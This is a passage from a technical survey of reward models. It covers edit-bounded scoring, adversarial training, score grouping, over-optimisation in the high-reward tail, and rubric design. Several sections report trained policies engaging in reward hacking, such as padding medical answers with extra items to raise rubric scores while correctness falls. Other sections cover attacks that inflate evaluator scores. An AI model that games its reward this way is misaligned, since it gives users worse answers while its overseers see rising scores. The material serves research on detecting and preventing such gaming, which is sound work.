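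The bound limits how much the two scores can differ, but not which is higher. An evaluator could still rank every correct proof above its flawed copy by scoring it 0.1 higher. But best-of-n selection usually compares answers written independently, and any stylistic quirk that adds more than 0.1 to an answer's score would outweigh the sign error.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the usual way to count edits, the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) built text classifiers in which each edit changes the margin between two classes by at most 1. They did this by dividing each layer's output by the most that one edit can change it. If the margin is 3.5, no three edits can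 change the decision.

The limit lowered accuracy considerably. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% accuracy, depending on how the researchers measured distances inside the network. Training with the limit gave 63% to 67%, when giving every sentence the same label would score about 56%. The guarantee against a single edit covered only 7% to 11% of sentences. Penalising a high limit during training, instead of keeping it fixed, produced either accurate classifiers with almost no guarantee or classifiers that gave nearly every sentence the same label.

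Some of this loss comes from the method. The classifiers have only one convolutional layer, and the guarantee misses many sentences that are safe. For one version, trying every possible single edit showed that 48.8% of test sentences were safe, but the guarantee covered only 14.6%. Sentences with a guarantee averaged 127 characters, compared with 98 for the rest, probably because one character matters less in a longer text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues have not extended the method to transformers, so it does not yet apply to current reward models.

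### Synonyms and antonyms

Language models trained to ignore edits that don't change the correct answer can also start to miss edits that do, much as robust digit classifiers ignored changes that turned one digit into another. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested this on a task where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

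They used two attacks. The first replaces any number of words with synonyms and succeeds if the model changes its answer. The second replaces one word with its antonym and succeeds if the model keeps its answer, even though the correct answer has presumably changed. The table gives percentages for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
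|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial training on synonyms | 87.0 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| Random synonym swaps throughout training | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Synonyms and antonyms together | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

The strongest protection against synonyms made the model noticeably worse at detecting antonyms. The milder protection in the second row added some robustness with almost no such effect. The method in the last row trains the network to represent a sentence similarly to its synonym version and differently from its antonym version. It greatly reduced the antonym errors but lost most of the protection against synonyms.

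An antonym does not always change the correct answer, so some antonym attacks counted as successful did not produce a real error. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of substituting an antonym, they found no significant trade-off on this task, though they did find one on a task about duplicate questions.

### Forbidding only increases

An attacker gains only from edits that raise the score. One might therefore forbid those and leave the evaluator free to lower its score as sharply as it likes. For every answer $y$ and every $y'$ one edit away, the rule would be

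$$r(y') \le r(y).$$

If the edit can be undone, however, $y$ is also one edit away from $y'$, and the same rule requires $r(y) \le r(y')$. The two scores must then be equal. Since insertions, deletions and replacements can turn any text into any other, the evaluator would have to give every answer the same score. Allowing a rise of up to $L$ per edit does not help, because each answer then bounds the other and the result is the two-sided limit again:

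$$r(y') \le r(y) + L \quad\text{and}\quad r(y) \le r(y') + L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |r(y) - r(y')| \le L.$$

To work, the rule must cover only edits that preserve or lower quality. Introducing a wrong sign into a correct proof is such an edit, but correcting the sign is not. The rule therefore requires the correct proof to score at least as high as the flawed one, without limiting how much higher. Replacing a word with a true synonym, or reversing the swap, preserves quality, so the rule correctly requires both versions to get the same score.

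It is hard to tell which edits qualify. Changing a sign can ruin a proof or repair it, so classifying that edit requires judging the proof, which is the task the evaluator was built for. Random typing errors and unrelated sentences, however, almost never improve a good answer, which may be why Tamber and colleagues could penalise score increases after such edits with so little loss of accuracy. Their training also applied the penalty only to the edits it sampled, so it never enforced the rule everywhere. Penalising score increases after fluent word swaps is riskier, because those swaps can improve a bad answer.

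### Equally good answers

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake of giving different scores to equally good answers. Suppose a prompt asks for a Wimbledon singles champion. "Roger Federer" and "Serena Williams" are equally good answers, and "Tiger Woods" is a bad one. A reward model that scores them 4.1, 3.4 and −2 correctly ranks both good answers above the bad one. But a policy trained on these scores will learn to answer "Roger Federer" more often than "Serena Williams", although the user has no preference between them.

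Reward models are rarely trained on ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out that the usual binary preference labeling discards pairs that people judged equal. Most benchmarks also use pairs with a better and a worse answer, so they measure only how well a model can tell the two apart.

Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, measure discriminative ability and specificity separately. A continuous score almost never gives two answers exactly the same value, so they treat scores within a tolerance $t$ as equal. Writing $q$ for true quality, the two measures are

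$$D(t) = P\big(r(a) - r(b) > t \,\big|\, q(a) > q(b)\big), \qquad S(t) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le t \,\big|\, q(a) = q(b)\big).$$

In their simplest model, quality is either 0 or 1, and the score is the quality plus noise spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2. Bad answers score between −1/2 and 1/2 and good ones between 1/2 and 3/2, so a good answer always scores higher than a bad one.

The difference between two independent noise terms has a triangular distribution from −1 to 1. The probability that it exceeds a value $c$ between 0 and 1 is $(1-c)^2/2$. A good answer fails to beat a bad one by more than $t$ only if the noise removes at least $1-t$ of the gap, which has probability $t^2/2$. Two equally good answers differ by more than $t$ with probability $(1-t)^2$, counting both directions. Therefore

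$$D(t) = 1 - \frac{t^2}{2}, \qquad S(t) = 1 - (1-t)^2 = t(2-t).$$

When the tolerance is zero, discriminative ability is perfect and specificity is zero. The average of the two is highest at $t = 2/3$, where discriminative ability is 7/9, specificity is 8/9 and the average is 5/6. No value of the tolerance makes the raw score perfect on both.

If a single cut at 1/2 turns every score above it into 1 and every other score into 0, all Wimbledon champions tie and all of them beat Tiger Woods. But the cut has to be in the right place. At 0.6, a tenth of the good answers would fall below it, so 18% of pairs of equally good answers would receive different scores.

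The word "noise" is slightly misleading here, because a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. If a stylistic habit raises the score, a policy can learn it. *One Bias After Another* found such effects in five strong reward models, including effects of length, flattery, overconfidence and the style of particular language models.

### Grouping scores into levels

Nobody knows in advance how many levels of quality a prompt allows or where one level ends and the next begins. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate both from the reward model's uncertainty. They score each answer four times with dropout switched on, which removes a random 2% of the network's internal signals each time. They use the spread of the four scores to estimate the noise.

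Assuming normally distributed noise, they calculate the probability that two answers' scores differ by less than a chosen amount. They put answers in the same group only if this probability passes a threshold for every pair in the group. They then rank the groups and give every answer in a group the same whole-number reward, based on the group's rank.

For two Skywork reward models, two answers can share a group only if there is at least an 80% probability that their true scores differ by less than 10 points. If the answers score 12 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 3, that probability is 92%, so they can share a group. If they score 12 and 3, it is 59%, so they cannot. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 4 points means that the higher-scoring answer should win 98% of the time, so either these reward models are far too confident or the grouping discards real differences in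 quality.

The Ties section of RewardBench 2 tests both measures because its prompts can have several correct answers as well as wrong ones. For each prompt, Viswanathan and colleagues set the tolerance at a tenth of the spread of scores. The last two columns use a stricter test, the percentage of prompts on which every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, raw | Specificity, grouped | All correct answers first, raw | All correct answers first, grouped |
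|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 | 99.0 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 88.2 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 | 68.6 | 36.3 |

Grouping raised specificity for every model, and for the two Skywork models it barely reduced discriminative ability. But it often put a correct and a wrong answer in the same group, and one such tie is enough to fail the strict test. Viswanathan and colleagues chose the settings using only 13 handwritten prompts, so other settings might give a better balance.

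### Policies trained on grouped scores

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether grouping scores stops a policy from exploiting a quirk in its reward model. To give the reward model a known quirk, they trained it on pairs of which 80% rewarded following instructions correctly and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". With raw scores, the policy first followed instructions better, then worse as it hedged more. It eventually hedged in almost every sentence of its answer to a riddle. With grouped scores, it hedged less and kept following instructions.

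They also compared raw and grouped scores from the four real reward models. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy and trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Grouping made training about 15% slower. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 47.2%.

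| Reward model | Weaker KL penalty, raw (%) | Weaker KL penalty, grouped (%) | Stronger KL penalty, raw (%) | Stronger KL penalty, grouped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Grouping helped most with reward models that damaged the policy. With ArmoRM, it more than doubled accuracy under the stronger penalty, but accuracy was still below its starting point. Where raw scores already worked well, grouping either added a point or two or made the results worse.

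Viswanathan and colleagues count ten clear improvements and no significant declines in 24 comparisons across three tests. The fall from 51.6% to 33.4% is not counted as significant because one of the three runs collapsed, which raised the standard deviation to 28 points. In that run, the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question.

### When excellent and acceptable answers are close

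The case for grouping depends on quality coming in a few levels, with gaps between them larger than the noise. This fits the Wimbledon question but fits an essay or a research plan much less well, since an excellent one may be only slightly better than an acceptable one by any measure the reward model has learned.

Suppose noise is normally distributed and excellent answers score, on average, one standard deviation higher than acceptable ones. The raw score ranks the excellent answer first 76% of the time. With a cut midway between the two averages, the excellent answer ranks first 47.8% of the time, ranks second 9.5% of the time, and ties 42.7% of the time. If a coin toss settles the ties, the excellent answer wins 69% of the time, seven percentage points less often than with the raw score. A grouping coarse enough to put both levels together would reduce this to 50%.

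Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, with two levels and normally distributed noise of any size, a cut midway between the levels gives a higher average of discriminative ability and specificity than the raw score. But that average is a poor guide when the levels are close. When they are half a standard deviation apart, the midway cut averages only 44%. An evaluator that gives every answer the same score averages 50%, because it has zero discriminative ability and perfect specificity.

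Limiting how much each edit can change the score makes the problem worse. The limit keeps the scores of a correct proof and its flawed copy close together, and grouping then treats small differences as ties. Combining the two methods could therefore remove a distinction that either one alone might have kept.

The experiments do not test this situation. Answers to the Ties prompts are either correct or wrong, and the three tests of the trained policies mostly check whether an answer is right or follows an instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that grouping could slow learning and lower the best performance a policy reaches.

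### Reward models that disagree about good answers

A related question is how well current reward models recognise the better of two good answers. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the pairs of answers on which reward models disagree most. They collected 1,000 prompts with five answers each, scored all the answers with ten reward models, and rescaled each model's scores to between 0 and 1. For every two models, they kept the ten pairs of answers on which the models' preferences differed most, 450 pairs in all. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, then chose the better answer in each pair. On a sample of 200 pairs, its choices matched those of the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

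The reward models agreed with this judge on 24.9% to 91.6% of the pairs selected for them. When two models prefer opposite answers, the judge can agree with only one of them, so the ten rates average almost exactly 50% by design and don't show how often the models err on ordinary answers. The order is still informative, because the model that came last, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork V2, ranks much higher on RewardBench 2.

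Luo and colleagues describe cases in which a reward model gave the better answer a lower score. One prompt was about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explained that mass suicide among lemmings is a myth spread by a 1958 Disney film, but the longer one also explained how the film-makers staged the scene and why lemmings migrate. The judge preferred the longer answer, but the Skywork V2 model gave it 0.319 and the shorter one 0.907. This would fit the finding in *One Bias After Another* that some recent reward models overcorrect for length, though the judge may also favour longer answers.

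Another prompt was about the wavelengths of light that hot metals emit. One answer gave the physical laws and the peak wavelength at several temperatures, while the other explained each formula in plain words and listed the colours that people would see. The judge preferred the second. A smaller Skywork V2 model scored the first slightly higher, at 0.389 against 0.292. ArmoRM also scored the second higher, but it gave the first only 0.021, close to the lowest score in the collection, even though that answer was detailed and largely correct. A reward model can evidently rank two answers as the judge does and still exaggerate the difference between them.

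Some of the cases are matters of taste. For a poem about Women's Day, the same eight-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model chose a regular, rhyming poem, while the judge chose a bolder one that rhymes "attitude" with itself. The judge had to pick one answer in every case, so its choices do not show whether it rated the better poem as excellent or only slightly better. In a case about calming an aggressive cat, the published scores contradict the description of which answer each model chose.

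Luo and colleagues also used 4,500 pairs selected in this way to train a reward model further. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, and its score on the Ties section rose from 57.0% to 64.1%. But its score on the Focus section, which tests whether answers stay on the subject, fell from 64.2% to 58.8%.

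## Optimising a score that is flat or wrong at the top

Reward models often disagree about which of two good answers is better. As training improves a policy, more of its answers come from the high-reward tail, so the reward model's errors there matter more. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the size of this effect.

### Why errors about the best outputs dominate

Suppose the true quality $q$ of the starting model's outputs for a given prompt is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An output with quality 0.9 is then better than 90% of those outputs. The evaluator gives each output a score $r = f(q)$, where $f$ describes the evaluator's errors. An exact evaluator has $f(q) = q$.

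With the usual KL penalty, weighted by β, the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by an exponential factor:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

A small β means strong optimisation. Zhang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's errors only reorder the outputs, so that the scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean true quality of the trained policy is then

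$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv},$$

where $g(u)$ is the true quality of the outputs that score $u$. The weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with the score, so errors at high scores count far more than errors at low ones. The KL divergence depends only on β and not on $f$, so one can compare evaluators with different errors at the same distance from the starting model.

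With β at 0.037, the KL divergence is 2.3, about the same as choosing the best of 26 answers. Outputs that score 1 become 27 times as likely as before, and those that score 0.5 become nearly 30,000 times less likely. About 93% of the policy's outputs now score above 0.9. Reversing the evaluator's ranking of the worst tenth of outputs would lower mean quality by less than a billionth.

### Errors in the top tenth

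The table shows the mean true quality, starting from 0.5, of a policy trained on each of three evaluators. All three rank the lower 90% of outputs correctly. One also ranks the top tenth correctly, another gives the whole top tenth the same score, and the third ranks the top tenth in reverse.

| KL divergence | Top tenth ranked correctly | Top tenth tied | Top tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.858 |
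| 2.3 | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.925 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

For the exact evaluator at a KL divergence of 2.3, the integral is almost exactly $1 - \beta$, or 0.963. For the reversed one it is approximately

$$0.9 + \beta - e^{-0.1/\beta}(0.1 + 2\beta) \approx 0.925.$$

Tied scores are not evenly spread, so the integral no longer applies, but the exponential formula for the best policy still does. Under strong optimisation, that policy produces only outputs from the top tenth. These all have the same score, so the policy does not select the better ones among them, and their average quality is 0.95. Limiting the policy to a tenth of the starting model's outputs gives a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.303, and further optimisation changes neither the quality nor the divergence.

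With the reversed evaluator, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 2.3, then falls to 0.91 at 3.6 and continues towards 0.90 while the score keeps rising. An evaluator error confined to a tenth of the starting model's outputs is therefore enough to cause over-optimisation.

Robust training could produce either fault if the evaluator learns to ignore small differences or to mark down unusual answers. Bukharin, Tamber and their colleagues tested adversarially trained reward models but did not examine the best answers separately, so their results do not settle whether this happens. If an evaluator ties its best answers, the loss is tiny at first, but the ties eventually limit how much the policy can improve. Tying the top 1% of answers instead of the top 10% raises that limit to 0.995, which the policy reaches at a KL divergence of about 4.6.

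Quality here is a rank, so the ceiling's effect depends on how much the top-ranked answers differ. When the top tenth of the starting model's answers to an easy question are all equally good, scoring them equally loses nothing. But if only one answer in a thousand contains a correct proof, a policy that writes top-tenth answers at random will fail 99% of the time.

Ties near the top are common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 language-model judges on 5,000 prompts. On a 1-to-10 scale, the judges nearly always gave the preferred answers high scores, often above 8, and the rejected answers only slightly lower ones. Even the best judges changed their ratings about a quarter of the time when asked again.

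The theorem leaves out noise, because it gives equally good outputs the same score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) includes it, for questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n selection first improves accuracy and then reduces it. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one after roughly $n^*$ samples, where

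$$\ln n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

If correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.4, it happens at about 23. An evaluator can therefore score correct answers higher on average and still fail under strong selection, because it gives a few wrong answers extremely high scores.

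### Rubrics that separate excellent answers

A developer needs examples of excellent answers to improve an evaluator's ranking of them, but the starting model rarely writes any. Answers from a stronger model are easy to get, but a reward model trained on them may learn the stronger model's style instead of what makes its answers good. When Zhang and colleagues tested this in medicine, policies trained with such a reward model did worse than policies trained with one that was trained on the starting model's own answers.

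They therefore used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a single prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Because the criteria concern an answer's content, the score should depend less on who wrote the answer. But two strong answers can easily meet the same criteria and tie.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a language model, write a rubric for each prompt and then refine it by comparing two answers, identifying what distinguished them, and adding or rewriting criteria to reflect the difference. When there were several rounds of refinement, each one began by scoring the available answers with the current rubric, and GPT-4.1 then compared the top two.

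One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a history of pain near the eye. Both answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric added a criterion for mentioning urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer did. With this and other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model, on each version of the rubrics. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to that of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The last two show the percentage of pairs in which the rubric and GPT-4.1 preferred the same answer, for pairs of strong answers (from Qwen3-8B) and pairs of weak ones (from the starting model).

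| Answers used to refine the rubric | General win rate | Medical win rate | Finance win rate | Agreement on strong answers | Agreement on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One excellent pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four excellent pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four excellent pairs from varied models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

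Refinement improved agreement most on strong answers, as intended, and win rates also rose. But the two best agreement figures come from different rubrics. The varied pairs gave the best policies but slightly lower agreement on strong answers than the four pairs from a single model.

Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as an error, so agreement below 50% does not mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. Counting ties this way also makes the improvement hard to interpret, because they do not report the number of ties. If the initial rubric tied a fifth of the strong pairs and refinement broke those ties at random, agreement would rise by ten percentage points, slightly more than the increase they found.

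GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this to avoid disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge, but the win rates therefore partly measure how well the rubrics capture GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, provides a more independent check. The policy trained on the initial rubrics scored 0.300 there, and the one trained on the most refined rubrics scored 0.351.

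In longer training runs on medical and financial prompts, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early, then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later. This fits the theorem, although the refined rubrics also had more criteria, which may in itself have made them harder to exploit.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

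The theorem describes a policy at the end of training and does not address how long training takes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can be extremely slow even with an evaluator that ranks every pair correctly, if the policy's likely outputs all get similar scores.

They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that an evaluator gives to the policy's own outputs for a prompt. In the simplest case, where each output has its own adjustable weight, training changes that weight at a rate proportional to

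$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. If all the likely outputs score close to the average, every such change is tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

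To test the idea, they trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and used ArmoRM's scores as the measure of true quality. They built five reward models from different mixtures of training pairs, and a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. The sixth ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.111. The other five had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs.

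True quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate but compressed scores than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the less accurate models worked better than ArmoRM's original scores. With longer training, the advantage of the less accurate models faded, and the quality they produced levelled off sooner than with the original scores and sometimes declined.

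After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy and 0.94 with the average of the two. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and Razin and colleagues built one of them to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy is not a general rule.

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate evaluator is always the best choice, however small the differences between scores. Compressing the scores therefore doesn't harm selection, though it slows training. A tie at the top harms both.

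Multiplying all the scores by a constant would restore the spread. GRPO does something similar by dividing each score's distance from the average for its group, the answers to the same prompt, by the group's standard deviation. But rescaling also enlarges the gain from an attack and any meaningless score differences between equally good answers. Limiting how much each edit can change the evaluator's score therefore gives no protection against an attacker if the developer multiplies the scores back up.

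Slow learning can also protect a policy from reward errors on rare outputs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) compares training on a flawed reward with training on the true one when the two differ only on outputs that are very rare at the start. Over a limited period, the resulting policies are nearly the same because rare outputs have little influence on the updates. For this to hold over longer training, the outputs must be exponentially rarer at the start. The proof covers a simplified policy that answers a single prompt.

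In the same setting, some scoring errors can speed up learning. Suppose a mediocre answer has a probability of 0.1 and a true reward 0.2 above average, while an excellent one has a probability of 0.001 and a true reward 0.8 above average. The first update favours the mediocre answer 25 times as strongly. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck on such an answer arbitrarily long, so scoring it too low can help. They also show that partial credit can slow progress if the starting model writes partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones.

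### When rubric scores rise and quality falls

Several 2026 studies trained policies on rubrics and found that the score rose while quality fell. Some of this mismatch came from the judge that applied the rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. As training went on, three leading models rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, they unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's newly marked criteria early in training and 65% by the end. For the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

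On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving and reached 0.316. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or accepting a related idea in place of the required one.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how much a judge's credit depends on the content it is supposed to reward. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and removed everything that satisfied it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. With judges like these, an answer that leaves out the required advice scores nearly as well as one that contains it.

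In their remedy, the judge rates whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, then uses the lowest rating. Together with other changes, including regularly revising the rubric, this raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with an ordinary rubric judge.

A better judge cannot correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. The three leading models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when Mahmoud and colleagues gave them the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

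About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. Listing useful facts is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria, because several easy points can make up for a missing decision that matters more than all of them. After a four-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria agreed on by physicians and not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

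The incentive was visible before training, when naming an extra medical item in an answer without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Giving credit only when all the criteria in a group were met, with their wording unchanged, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. A fuller version with rewritten groups and explicit conditions for failure reached 36.8. Limiting the length of answers had almost no effect. The fuller version still recovered less than 40% of the loss, so missing criteria of the kind Mahmoud and colleagues describe may account for much of the rest.

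These results also depend on the task and the judge. On writing tasks, ordinary rubric training improved the answers. In science, one judge working without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons, and another preferred it in 90%. For medical answers, a model fine-tuned on a published set of good responses scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, higher than the untrained model and every rubric-trained policy.

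A rising total score can also hide declines in its parts. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that scores for some aspects of quality fell steadily as the total rose, and that policies favoured the aspects with the most criteria. Their method compares answers separately on each aspect, so that an aspect with many criteria does not dominate. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead randomly omits some criteria during training, and tracks over-optimisation by the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family.

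### When to merge scores and when to separate them

Merging close scores can stop a policy from learning meaningless preferences, as Viswanathan and colleagues found with grouped rewards. The theorem, however, calls for fine distinctions among the best answers, and Razin and colleagues' result favours a wide spread of scores. These recommendations seem to conflict, but they concern different parts of the spread:

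$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\,|\,q]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\,|\,q)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the spread between answers of different quality, and the second is the spread among equally good answers. Reward variance includes both, but Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the first helps a policy learn and the second harms it. A developer should therefore give equally good answers the same score and keep the scores distinct when answers differ in quality, however close those scores are.

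GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so differences of a few thousandths between eight equally good answers become full-sized updates. If all eight scores tie exactly, the prompt has no effect on the policy. That is the right result if the answers are equally good, but it wastes the prompt if one of them is better.

As a policy improves, the evaluator needs to distinguish between answers higher on the scale. If an evaluator gave credit only to the top tenth of answers, all eight answers in a group would fail 43% of the time at the start of training. If it instead gave the top tenth the same score, 43% of groups would be tied once 90% of the policy's answers had reached that level. Ties in the lower half of the original range matter early in training, but no longer matter at a KL divergence of 2.3, where an exact evaluator's policy writes fewer than one answer in 700,000 from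 that half.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, studied a model that alternated between learning to answer and learning to write rubrics. The share of groups in which every answer had the same score stayed at 27% to 32% through step 800, then reached 44% at step 1,000. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training.

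When the answers in a group tie, their method skips the group if the answers are nearly identical in wording and meaning. If the answers vary, it treats the tie as a failure of the rubric, stores two of the answers and later trains the model to write a rubric that separates them.

But varied answers can be equally good. A policy asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 could correctly name either Novak Djokovic or Simona Halep, and the two answers should tie. Chen and colleagues' method could treat this tie as a failure. When two stored answers have the same score, the method uses a fixed rule to pick one as better, then rewards rubrics that widen the gap in that answer's favour. It could therefore teach the evaluator a preference that no user has.

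Rubric refinement carries the same risk, because a language model asked what distinguishes two answers will nearly always name some difference. The criterion about urgent imaging was worth adding because it affects the patient's care. To tell such a criterion from a meaningless one, a developer has to check whether relevant experts, or at least a judge that did not write the rubric, also prefer the answers that meet it.

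## Rejecting doubtful outputs and spending more computation

An evaluator can withhold a score when its confidence is low. This avoids some wrong scores, but it also withholds some that would have been correct. Best-of-n selection cannot choose an unscored output, so any good outputs left unscored are lost unless a person reviews them.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of rejecting doubtful outputs to Chow's 1970 work on how to balance the harm of an error against the harm of a refusal. For an evaluator that can refuse to score an output, coverage is the share of all outputs it scores, and the false-rejection rate is the share of sound (non-deceptive) outputs it refuses. Requiring more confidence before scoring usually reduces errors among the scored outputs, but it also reduces coverage.

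### Detecting an attack and resisting it

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that detecting an altered picture is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems. His detector is a classifier that can also reject its input. It is robust on a picture $x$ up to radius ε if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Rejecting the unaltered picture counts as an error, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

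Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that always outputs a label. If the detector accepts the input picture $\hat{x}$, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that picture.

Suppose the attacker moved $x$ by at most ε/2. The original $x$ is then within the search range, and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds something. Any picture $x'$ that it finds satisfies

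$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector is robust up to ε, so the label it gives $x'$ is correct. A detector that is robust at ε therefore yields a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2 and at least the same clean accuracy.

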